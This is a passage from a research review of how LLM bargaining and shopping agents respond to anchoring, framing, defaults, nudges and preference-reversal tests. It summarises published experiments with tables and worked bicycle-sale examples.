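Language made more difference in Liang and Xu's negotiations. When they restricted the agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share of the gain rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5 mini, while the seller's share rose with Google's two stronger models. A firm therefore can't assume that a numbers-only channel is neutral. It is still unknown whether such a channel weakens anchoring. Testing this would require two opening prices, each tried with and without language.

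### When following the opening is reasonable

An opening price can carry information, which is the main objection to calling its effect on the final price a fault. A seller with high costs has reason to ask for more, so a sensible buyer should take a high opening price as a sign that the seller's lowest acceptable price may also be high.

Suppose the bicycle buyer thinks the seller's limit is equally likely to be $30 or $50, and that sellers open at either $72 or $84. A seller with the $50 limit opens at $84 in 80% of cases, and one with the $30 limit does so in 40%. After an opening of $84, the probability that the limit is $50 is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, and the expected limit is $43.33. After $72, the probability is one quarter and the expected limit is $35. A buyer that aims for the midpoint between the expected limit and its own $60 limit should pay about $4 more after the higher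 opening. In the earlier example it paid $8 more, so about half of that increase would be reasonable.

A buyer that ignores the seller's prices can lose deals. Oh and colleagues tested a method that raises the buyer's offer steadily from 50% to 100% of its budget, whatever the seller does, so the seller's opening price cannot anchor the buyer's offers. When six newer models used this method to buy a single product, they closed 36.2% of deals on average, compared with 96.4% when they chose their own offers. The method also ignores every later offer from the seller, so the lost deals cannot be attributed to ignoring the opening price alone.

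How much a buyer can learn from an opening offer depends on how the seller chose it. The sellers that Ríos and colleagues studied often opened at 50 or another multiple of 5, whatever their costs. A buyer that knew this would give their opening offers little weight. The buyers in the experiment had no way of knowing it, so following the opening offer could have been a reasonable mistake.

A randomly drawn opening price can show whether the opening anchors the final price or just informs the buyer about the seller's limit, provided that the agents are told it is random. For example, a computer could pick $72 or $84 for the bicycle, and the prompt could explain that the seller did not choose the price. The opening would then give no information about the seller's limit, so the buyer should estimate that limit at $40 in both cases. If the average final price still differs by more than sampling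 noise can explain, the difference is due to anchoring.

Both openings should be above the buyer's $60 limit. Otherwise the lower one might be worth accepting, and the two versions would no longer be payoff-equivalent. If the seller is scripted to follow a rule that doesn't depend on the opening, any difference comes from the buyer. If prices vary between runs with a standard deviation of $5, about 100 runs of each opening would detect a $2 effect four times in five.

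None of the studies here has run this test. Oh and colleagues set the opening price themselves, but the buyer saw it as the seller's asking price. Montero-Porras and colleagues used arbitrary pre-filled numbers, but they didn't tell the models that the numbers were arbitrary, and there was no seller to bargain with.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has most of the necessary setup. It tested 13 models against a program that randomly draws a limit, urgency and bargaining stance, then makes offers by a fixed rule with some randomness. The models can't see these traits or the rule. The program's opening offer depends on its traits, so a good bargainer should learn something about them from that offer.

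The benchmark also provides another way to separate learning from anchoring. Because the researchers know the rule, they can calculate exactly what the offers so far reveal about the program's traits, and in one condition they give the model this calculation. They use it to find out why models bargain badly, but it could also be used to study openings. If two different openings led to the same calculated beliefs and the model still paid more after the higher one, the information in the opening could not be the reason.

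## The same incentives told as a different story

A buyer may learn something about the seller's costs from an opening price. A story can suggest who the seller is, what the buyer stands to lose or which version of the deal is normal, without changing any price. The buyer pays $55 for the bicycle whether the seller is a dealer or a friend, and whether the seller calls delivery standard or an upgrade.

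### Business partners and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four games, each set in five different stories, with 300 runs of each combination. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 2. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

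In the business story, the model was a chief executive about to meet the head of another firm. In the friendship story, it and a friend each had to choose between two codes of conduct. The rules and points came in a separate prompt, which was the same for every story. *Same Game, Different Story* later read the cooperation rates off the published charts, so these figures are approximate:

| Game | GPT-4: business | GPT-4: friends | LLaMa-2: business | LLaMa-2: friends | GPT-3.5: business | GPT-3.5: friends |
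|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 99% | 3% | 91% | 9% | 32% |
| Snowdrift | 0% | 99% | 14% | 93% | 13% | 34% |
| Stag hunt | 82% | 100% | 57% | 100% | 17% | 34% |
| Prisoner's delight | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% | 19% | 43% |

GPT-4's robustness score in the prisoner's dilemma would be about 0.05, close to the minimum. GPT-3.5's choices changed much less, but it showed no better grasp of the games. It defected in most runs of the prisoner's delight, where cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, so these effect sizes describe only older models.

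The two stories also gave the model different goals. The chief executive had to pick the strategy that would earn the firm the most profit, while the friend had to pick the code that would most benefit the friendship and fit the friend's own values. According to both prompts, the points measured success at that goal, so defecting still scored higher in the prisoner's dilemma. But it makes little sense for betraying a friend to benefit the friendship most, so GPT-4 may have ignored the points. When Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain a decision to cooperate, it wrote that "the value placed on our friendship would carry weight beyond this interaction".

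The other three stories, about diplomacy, a promotion and environmental policy, all set self-interested goals. GPT-4 behaved much as it did in the business story, though it cooperated somewhat more in the environmental one, where the points also stood for the company's public image. This suggests that the stated goal affected GPT-4 more than the setting did.

In another experiment, retelling the game as a story changed the models' behavior little. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60% and is then split equally. Players also choose between a group that can reward and punish its members and one that can't. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, an early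 reasoning model from OpenAI, contributed 5.4. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as a narrative, Llama still sustained cooperation and o1-mini still gradually stopped cooperating.

This is weak evidence that stories have no effect. The main experiment had only five runs for each of these two models. The players in a run react to each other, so their 105 contributions are far from independent. The researchers also compared broad patterns of behaviour, which could stay the same even if average contributions changed by a few tokens.

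The game itself may also have weakened the story's influence. The players could see what everyone had contributed in earlier rounds, so they did not need a story to guess how the others would behave. Lorè and Heydari's games lasted one round, so the story was the model's only clue about the other player's character.

### Lives, gains and losses

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked models to vote in a life-or-death ballot. Voters who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if fewer than half of all voters choose B. The first prompt described the outcomes for the individual: choose A and you will survive, choose B and you may die. The second described them for the groups: if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than half choose B, everyone will survive.

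The researchers gave each model each prompt five times and pooled the replies by family. All eight families chose B more often under the second prompt. Claude models went from choosing B in 3 of 40 replies to 39 of 40, Llama models from 5 of 45 to all 45, and GPT models from 2 of 99 to 67 of 100. Grok models shifted least, from 14 of 40 to 21 of 40, a change that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.070).

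The 40 Claude replies to each prompt came from eight models, so they are not 40 independent observations. Even so, chance cannot explain the change. At most three of the eight models ever chose B under the first prompt, and at most one ever failed to choose it under the second, so at least four went from never choosing B to always choosing it.

Wang and Zhang present the prompts as logically equivalent, but the second one leaves more for the reader to infer. It doesn't state that A voters survive when A wins or cover an exact tie. It also links only B with everyone surviving, although everyone would also survive if all chose A. The main change is in emphasis, from one voter's survival to the group's, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of describing an outcome as a gain or a loss.

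*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested gains and losses more directly. It drew on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, which predicts that people gamble more when they face a loss. In each of seven stories, the model could take half a point for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all worth half a point on average.

One version of each story described an opportunity and the other a threat. Five models answered each version 25 times: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. This is how often they chose one of the two gambles:

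| Story | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 92% | 11% |
| Naval crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Border dispute, in French | 75% | 60% |
| Company merger | 34% | 38% |
| Trade route dispute | 12% | 18% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

The models gambled more in the loss version of four stories, but much less in the loss version of the career story. A firm that knew only that its agent faced a loss could not predict whether the agent would take more or less risk.

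The championship game has the largest effect, but it is poor evidence of framing because the two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, so even half a point could win the title, and the safe option guarantees it. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and the options only prevent the opponent from adding up to 2 more points, so playing safe can't save the title. A coach who cared only about winning would have good reason to play safe only in the gain version.

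The merger is the closest of the seven to bargaining. The model could accept the current terms, make a counteroffer or demand much better terms, though no model ever chose the last option. The average rate of counteroffers barely differed between the versions because the models changed in opposite directions. In the loss version, where the company was losing market share, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning made counteroffers 24 percentage points less often and GPT-4o 20 points less often, while the other three models made them 8 to 12 points more often. Neither drop is significant at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 for five models, although Claude's is very close (*p* = 0.0102, against 0.0206 for GPT-4o). The drops are therefore only weak evidence that an agent for a struggling company may settle too early.

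Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same gambles in mathematical notation, without a story. The models called the options equally good in 396 of 400 replies, in both the gain and loss versions. When Payne made them choose, they took the certain half point every time. Payne concludes that the framing effect comes from the language of the stories.

The mathematical version may also have changed the goal. In its worked answers, o3 starts from a value function in which a point is always worth the same, so only the average result matters and the options must be equally good. The stories leave the model to decide how much risk is acceptable. To test whether the language alone is responsible, an experimenter would need to add to the story that only the average number of points counts.

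The options have the same average payoff, so switching between them doesn't change a model's expected points. A small bias has its largest effect on such close decisions, as it did when models chose between equally attractive hotels. Payne's results therefore can't show whether a loss story would make a model choose a clearly worse option. If the certain option were worth 0.7 points and the gambles still averaged 0.5, each switch to a gamble would lose the model 0.2 points on average.

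### Defaults and upgrades

A seller can also give the same terms a different label. In *The Negotiation Trap*, Engel (2024) asked GPT-4o to advise a firm that sells custom video screens under three contracts. The gold contract guarantees a delivery date, the silver one lets the firm move the date, and the bronze one lets the firm cancel.

In one version, the website ticked bronze in advance and called the other two contracts "upgrades". In another, it ticked gold in advance and called the others "savings options". A third version had no labels and no contract ticked in advance. Engel asked each question 100 times, and the estimates imply these average prices:

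| Contract | No labels | "Upgrades" | "Savings options" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | €22,900 | €24,100 | €21,200 |
| Silver | €26,400 | €26,900 | €24,100 |
| Gold | €29,200 | €29,700 | €27,300 |

GPT-4o recommended charging about €2,900 more for the same bronze contract when it was presented as the default, with upgrades above it, than when it was presented as a way to save. Engel also asked how many screens the firm would sell and calculated the profit, which was 14% higher with the "upgrades" wording than with the "savings options" wording.

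All three menus did better than a single standard contract, and the one without labels did best. Its profit was about 5% higher than with "upgrades", though that gap is about 1.9 standard errors and could be chance. These results therefore don't show that the word "upgrade" raises profits. The evidence is clearer that the "savings" version lowered the estimated profit.

Engel changed the label and the pre-ticked contract together, so either could explain the difference in results. GPT-4o predicted that the pre-ticked contract would sell best. Bronze, pre-ticked under "upgrades", made up 50 of 111 predicted sales, and gold, pre-ticked under "savings options", made up 63 of 116. This may be a good prediction, since people often keep defaults. GPT-4o was forecasting what customers would do, not buying or bargaining itself. It also estimated prices and sales in separate conversations, so it never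 had to weigh a higher price against lost customers.

Language models also keep defaults when they shop. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents choose between two products in each of six categories in a simulated online supermarket. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a third of the agents, the shop preselected one product in each category. Each product was the default for half of these agents, so they would have chosen the default 50% of the time if it had no influence.

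The default won 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning effort. Even if agents without reasoning always kept the default when it was the product they would have chosen anyway, they must have kept it about 84% of the time when it was the other product, because the two cases average 92%. Reasoning helped some models much more than others. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it cut the default's share from 84% to 48%, which is about what chance would produce.

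Another third of the agents saw a note that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. They chose that product 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Halimeh and colleagues treat both results as susceptibility to nudges, small changes in presentation that steer a choice without restricting it. But a satisfaction rating is information about quality, and a sensible shopper with little other information would use it.

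The agents had little other information to guide them, because the user asked them to select their "preferred product" for a meal with friends without giving a budget or any tastes. The experiment shows that a default can decide a choice the user has left open, but not that it would make an agent exceed a stated price limit.

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh compared models with people in a game with a clear goal. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. Players choose between baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to reveal individual prizes first. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to members of the GPT-5 family, with about 300 to 340 trials of each nudge per model.

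People accepted a default basket about 88% of the time, and several models accepted it at least 99% of the time. Accepting can be sensible because looking for a better basket uses up points. Following misleading hints is better evidence of a fault. When the game highlighted information that was not the most useful, people used it 57% of the time, and most models used it 83% to 100% of the time.

Models that reasoned for longer resisted unhelpful nudges better, but the researchers estimate that running such agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much. Cheaper remedies look less promising. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), which used the same kind of game, reports that models remained more sensitive to nudges than people after standard attempts to make their decisions more human-like.

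Persuasive wording can also reach an agent through articles that compare products. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (2026) introduces FramingBench, a benchmark that rewrites these articles with 19 influence techniques from advertising and communication research while keeping the product specifications the same. The benchmark covers ten kinds of consumer product. Rewriting affected the rankings of all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4 and a Claude Sonnet model. One technique put a chosen product first in 76% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how well the other 18 work.

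Standard defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, helped little. Cleaning the documents before the model read them worked better, and so did having the user state the criteria for a good product. The benefit of stating criteria fits the earlier evidence that choices are more stable when the prompt determines them. FramingBench tests rankings, not bargaining, but a ranking can affect which seller the agent approaches first.

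### When a story is a good reason to choose differently

A story can be evidence about what other people will do, so a model that changes its choice when the story changes may be responding sensibly. For example, friends are more likely to cooperate than rival executives. People respond to such cues too. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which participants played the same game differently depending on whether it had a Wall Street or a community label.

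Whether this defence works depends on the game. Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. Cooperating is the better choice if

10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) > 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* is above one sixth. If the business story suggests a *q* of 10% and the friendship story a *q* of 90%, a player who cares only about points should switch from defecting to cooperating.

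The same reasoning could explain some of the votes for B in the life-or-death ballot. If a model assumes that the other voters have read the same prompt, wording that makes B attractive also gives it a reason to expect them to choose B, which is as safe as A if most voters choose it.

In the snowdrift game, expectations should have the opposite effect. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone cooperator gets 3 and a lone defector gets 10. Cooperating earns more points only if *q* is *below* one sixth, so a player who expects a friend to cooperate should defect. GPT-4 instead went from never cooperating in the business story to cooperating 99% of the time in the friendship story. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more at every value of *q*. Expectations about the other player therefore cannot justify GPT-4's change in either game if only its own points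 count.

The friendship goal is a better explanation, but it has to involve more than maximizing the two players' combined points. If a player in the prisoner's dilemma values a friend's points as much as its own and is sure the friend will cooperate, defecting still gives a higher combined total than cooperating, 12 points against 10. To cooperate, the player also needs a norm such as not profiting at a friend's expense, which the story plausibly supplies.

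Some principals would want their agent to follow that norm. Someone buying a bicycle from a friend may be happy to pay a little more, and can say so in the prompt. But a stranger can write "as a friend, I'll let you have it for $58", and an agent that becomes more generous whenever the seller mentions friendship would cost its principal money. Lorè and Heydari warn that an adversary may choose a framing deliberately and that models may not notice.

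To test whether the story itself changes the choice, an experimenter has to hold fixed everything the story might otherwise imply:

- **The goal:** both prompts say what the points or dollars are worth to the player and that nothing else counts.
- **The other side's behaviour:** both give the same rule for it, for example that a computer makes the other player's choice and cooperates half the time.
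- **The starting point and the result:** a gain version and a loss version begin from the same position and give the same final totals.
- **The origin of a default or label:** both say that the experimenter picked it at random, so it carries no recommendation.
- **The future:** both say that the players will not meet again and that nobody will learn what they chose.

Stating these facts may not be enough. Lorè and Heydari told GPT-4 in their prompts that the players would interact only once, and it still appealed to the friendship beyond the game. The experimenter should ask the model, in separate conversations, what each outcome is worth and how likely the other player is to cooperate. If the answers differ between the stories, the model hasn't treated the two prompts as the same problem.

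For the bicycle, one prompt could describe the seller as a dealer and the other as the buyer's friend. Both would say that the buyer wants only to save money and gains from any total below $60, and that a computer has set a final price of $55. The agent should accept in both cases. Running the same two stories without these extra statements would show how much of any difference comes from goals and expectations that the agent infers from the stories. A firm needs both results because the prompts it uses will rarely include such detailed statements.

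## Asking for a price and asking for a choice

A bargaining agent names a price when it makes an offer and chooses whether to accept or reject when it receives one. Procedure invariance requires the prices it names and the choices it makes to imply the same preferences.

If the principal has stated a limit, software can check either a price or a choice against it. But principals rarely put a dollar figure on everything they care about, such as faster delivery or a shorter commute, so the agent has to supply the missing figures itself.

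### Preference reversal in people

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between imaginary bets, two at a time. One pair was:

- **Safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Riskier bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students imagined they owned each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the safer bet in 51% of pairs, but they gave it the higher price in only 12%. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

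Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation resembles anchoring. Someone who has to name a price starts from the amount to win and lowers it, usually by too little when the chance of winning is small. Someone who has to choose has no such starting point and can compare the two bets directly. In a second experiment, the size of the prizes affected the students' prices but not their choices, while the size of the losses affected only their choices.

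Careless answers can't explain the result. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p*, and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. The shares of the four possible combinations of answers then determine *p*(1 − *p*). In the first experiment this came to 0.295, but *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25. At the nearest possible value, *p* = 0.5, the two directions of reversal should have been equally common, but one was far more common than the other.

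In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, 14 students played for real money and could reconsider their answers twice. One student chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 points all three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. If he would trade at those prices, an experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one, buy that back for 400 and start again, gaining 150 points a round. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this cycle of trades, known as a "money pump", and two refused to change anything.

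The effect has held up well in people. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the same two psychologists found it among casino patrons in Las Vegas. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports a similar pattern with delayed payments, where people tend to choose the earlier payment but put a higher value on the later one. A bargainer that trades price against payment dates makes the same kind of comparison.

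Collins and James (2015) reported that reversals became less common when several people set the prices in a market. Live haggling might therefore produce fewer reversals than isolated questions, but the model experiments described below all used isolated questions.

### Four models and 28 pairs of gambles

A 2026 experiment gave similar gambles to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In separate conversations, each model chose between two gambles, named a selling price for the first and named a selling price for the second. The experiment used 28 pairs in which one gamble had a better chance of winning and the other had a larger prize, and eight control pairs in which one gamble was simply better. Each task was run ten times with every combination of three prompt formats and the lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

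Let *p* be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and *q* the probability that a price it names for the safer gamble is higher than one it names for the riskier gamble. If the experimenter pairs a choice with two prices at random, they disagree with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

The first term is the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the safer gamble but prices the riskier one higher. The second is the opposite reversal, in which it chooses the riskier gamble but prices the safer one higher. Like a flip rate, the sum of the two terms includes sampling noise. Subtracting the second term from the first gives *p* − *q*, in which the noise averages out.

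The table compares the models' results in the main prompt format with those of the students:

| | Chose safer, priced riskier higher | Chose riskier, priced safer higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, lowest reasoning | 38.9% | 9.5% | 29.4 points |
| Models, highest reasoning | 25.4% | 5.3% | 20.1 points |
| 173 students, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% | 39.4 points |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% | 27.3 points |
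| 66 students, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% | 14.4 points |

More reasoning cut the total disagreement from 48.4% to 30.7% and the systematic part by about a third. All four models improved, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The models reversed their preferences about as often as people did, though the comparison is rough because the gambles differed.

The models rarely contradicted themselves on the control pairs, so they could tell a better gamble from a worse one. They were less consistent when they had to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize. An agent selling a bicycle faces the same trade-off when one buyer offers $50 in cash and another offers $100 but may not turn up. If it behaves like these models, it will tend to choose the cash buyer, yet ask for more money to give up the $100 offer than to give up the $50 one.

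A buyer's agent may be less affected. The students overpriced riskier bets by $3.56 on average when they named selling prices, but not when they named buying prices. The experiment on models asked only for selling prices, so it did not test whether the same is true of them.

The experimenter is cautious about the cause, because a provider's reasoning setting may change several things at once. At the highest settings, the models wrote about ten times as much visible text, but length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini improved without writing longer answers. The models may give more weight to the prize when they name a price, as people do. They may also recognise a famous experiment and reproduce the human pattern from their training text, or switch between several rankings that are each consistent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though gambles that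 look unlike the classic ones would help to test whether the models are reproducing a known result.

The result is also limited because the models answered in separate conversations, with no memory of their earlier answers, whereas the students contradicted answers they had given in the same session. An agent in a negotiation can see a price it has already named and may stick to it.

### Two checks on dollar values

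In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models on purchases that involve no gamble, namely flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some systems already ask a model how much a person would value various options, fit a utility function (a rule that gives each option a number) to the answers, and pick the option with the highest number. This method makes sense only if one set of values could have produced all the answers, apart from sampling noise.

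Ford and colleagues define an offer's utility as the item's value minus its price:

*u* = *v*(*x*) − *p*,

where *v*(*x*) is the most the person would pay for item *x*, and *p* is now the price. This is the same calculation as the buyer's gain from a deal. They asked each model two kinds of question about a person whose preferences they described in a sentence or two. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item, without showing a price. The other showed two offers and asked how much the second one's price would have to change to make them equally good. A positive answer means that the second offer could cost more, so it is the better one.

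The first check compares a direct answer with a sum of steps. Suppose a model says that flight B could cost $30 more before it was only as good as flight A, and that flight C could cost $25 more before it was only as good as B. Asked directly about A and C, it should say $55, because B's utility cancels out:

[*u*(B) − *u*(A)] + [*u*(C) − *u*(B)] = *u*(C) − *u*(A).

If it says $40, the check fails by $15. This is stricter than transitivity, which concerns only the order of the offers.

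The second check compares a direct answer with two separately stated values. Suppose the model gives $500 and $430 as the most the person would pay for two flights, which cost $400 and $350. The first offer is then worth $100 to the person and the second $80, a difference of $20. When asked to compare them directly, the model should answer that the second flight would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally good. If it answers instead that the second could cost $15 more, the two results are $35 apart. Software would then buy the first flight if it relied on the stated values, but the second if it relied on the direct answer.

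### Why most failures did not reverse the choice

The researchers wrote three descriptions of a customer for each kind of purchase, such as a traveller who cares most about a low fare. They asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each. For each of the nine descriptions, they then searched for the item values that best fitted the model's average answers and tested whether the remaining errors were too large to be noise.

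The claim that one shared utility fitted within every description failed for all six models. Five models failed on all nine descriptions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four. The typical error after the best fit was 1.6% to 6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Hotels may look worse partly because their fit had only three adjustable values to match 23 average answers, while the fit for flights had 19 values to match 38.

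These are the results of the two checks:

| Model | First check failed (of 96) | Second check failed (of 48) | Choice reversed in second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

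The second check fails whenever the gap between the two estimates is too large to be noise. The last column counts only supported reversals, in which one estimate clearly favours the first offer and the other clearly favours the second. If the stated values favoured the second flight by $60 and the direct answer favoured it by $95, the gap would again be $35, but the agent would buy the same flight either way. A reversal requires two offers close enough in value for the gap to change which one is favoured.

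For example, hotels had by far the largest errors but only 1 of the 19 reversals, while flights had 12. The rooms ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so one offer was probably often much better than the other.

GPT-5.5 and Qwen each had one reversal in 48 comparisons, which could be chance. If a model's answers were consistent, a reversal would occur only when one of the two estimates was significant in the wrong direction, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Claude had six reversals, too many to explain by chance.

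Qwen's low failure rate doesn't mean it is the most consistent model. Its typical error for apartments was $65, larger than GPT-5.5's $52, yet Qwen failed on none of the three apartment descriptions and GPT-5.5 failed on all three. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more from call to call, which makes a gap of the same size harder to distinguish from noise.

An agent that only has to pick the better of two offers could tolerate most of these failures. They do more harm to a bargainer, because it may put the number itself into an offer. In the flight example, if the second airline asked what it would take to win the sale, the agent would demand $20 off using its stated values or agree to pay $15 extra using its direct answer, a $35 difference in price.

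The first check matters when the other side asks for many small concessions. Ford and colleagues split four simple changes, such as a shorter flight, into more and more steps. With 2 steps, the sum of GPT-5.5's answers for each step differed from its direct answer for the whole change by 5.8% of the price on average, and with 16 steps by 11.6%. For GPT-OSS 120B, the difference rose from 8.3% to 36.2%. These results suggest that an agent could agree to a series of small upgrades whose total price it would have refused at the start, though four changes are too few to establish a general rule.

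Some of the failures may be reasonable. The formula assumes that a dollar matters equally at every price, but it doesn't for someone with a fixed budget, and one of the apartment descriptions mentions a "reasonable rental budget". The question about a single item is also ambiguous. A model asked for the most someone would pay for a hotel room may answer with the going rate, assuming the person could book elsewhere. The researchers used one wording for each kind of question, so another wording might have narrowed the gap.

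### The missing human comparison

Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so their audit can show that a model's two answers disagree, but not which is closer to what the customer wants. An experimenter could find out by asking people to describe their preferences, having a model answer both kinds of question for them, and then asking the people the same questions. If the model's direct comparisons matched theirs better than its stated values did, developers would know which kind of question to use.

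The same experiment would show whether models are less consistent than the people they act for. Across the six models, the second check failed in 73% of comparisons. If people failed as often and on the same pairs, the models might be reproducing a human habit, and people would lose little consistency by letting an agent bargain for them. If people failed much less often, the agent would add errors of its own. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments showed that people's prices and choices can disagree badly, but they were pricing gambles, so we can't use their results to judge how consistent people are about flights and apartments.

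### Stated principles and actual choices

A principal might try to avoid the problem by asking an agent how it makes decisions. Economists call such answers stated preferences, and the preferences they infer from choices revealed preferences. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the two using 23 general questions, each followed by specific cases. Their measure was

*D* = |P(*A* in the specific cases) − P(*A* in the general question)|,

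where *A* is the principle the model favours in general. They estimated the second probability from ten paraphrases of the question. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one of their cases, which resembles a pay negotiation, GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. When the prompt described a colleague who had contributed 5% less but insisted on an equal bonus, the model's explanation was that he wanted to maximise his pay. When the prompt said that "you" had done the same, its explanation was that performance is hard to measure. A bargainer that reasons this way may apply a fairness principle only when it suits its own side.

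Other deviations in the study are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 said it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then declined to steer a car into two people to save five. Someone could consistently accept the first trade and reject the second. Another general question asked whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, which is about other people's preferences, not the model's own. The averages of 0.37 and 0.36 therefore overstate how often the models broke their own principles.

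The gap also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked the values once by what each model said and once by what it chose in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its two rankings was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its stronger preferences counted. When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell close to zero or below, because few clear choices remained.

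Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made a more exact comparison using medical decisions. Four models estimated the probability that a patient was ill and then, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers also asked each model how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would be. Combined with the model's own probabilities, these answers predicted only 24% to 58% of its decisions. Severity values that the researchers inferred from the decisions accounted for 61% to 82%, though these had the advantage of being fitted to the same decisions. Even so, for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, predictions based on its answers were less accurate than picking one of the three actions at random.

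These results are a reason to observe what an agent chooses rather than ask what it values. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does this with hotel rooms, varying the prices and inferring from the model's choices how much it values each feature. For the bicycle, a developer could offer the selling agent $40, $45, $50 and $55 in many separate conversations and find the price it accepts half the time. If the agent then used that price as the minimum for its own offers, its offers would be consistent with its answers.

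Both could still be wrong for the principal, who may value a quick sale more or less than the model assumes. The principal can instead state the figure, for example that each week's delay costs $5, but the developer would still need to check the agent's choices. When Yamin and colleagues told their models which costs to use, the decisions usually moved in the right direction, but many moved too little or too far, and some moved the wrong way.

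## Whether one ranking lies behind a model's choices

A model whose prices and choices disagree could still have one ranking of deals that it reports inaccurately. That would help its principal, because anyone who worked out the ranking could predict the model's choices. But the model may switch between several rankings, or have none. To find out, researchers collect many choices between pairs of options, control for wording and order, and test whether a single ranking plus random noise could have produced the results.

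### What one noisy ranking predicts

The standard description of a noisy ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option *i* a score θᵢ. The probability of choosing *i* over *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*i* over *j*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

This is Kireyev's formula for hotel choices without the position bias, so two offers with equal scores each win half the time.

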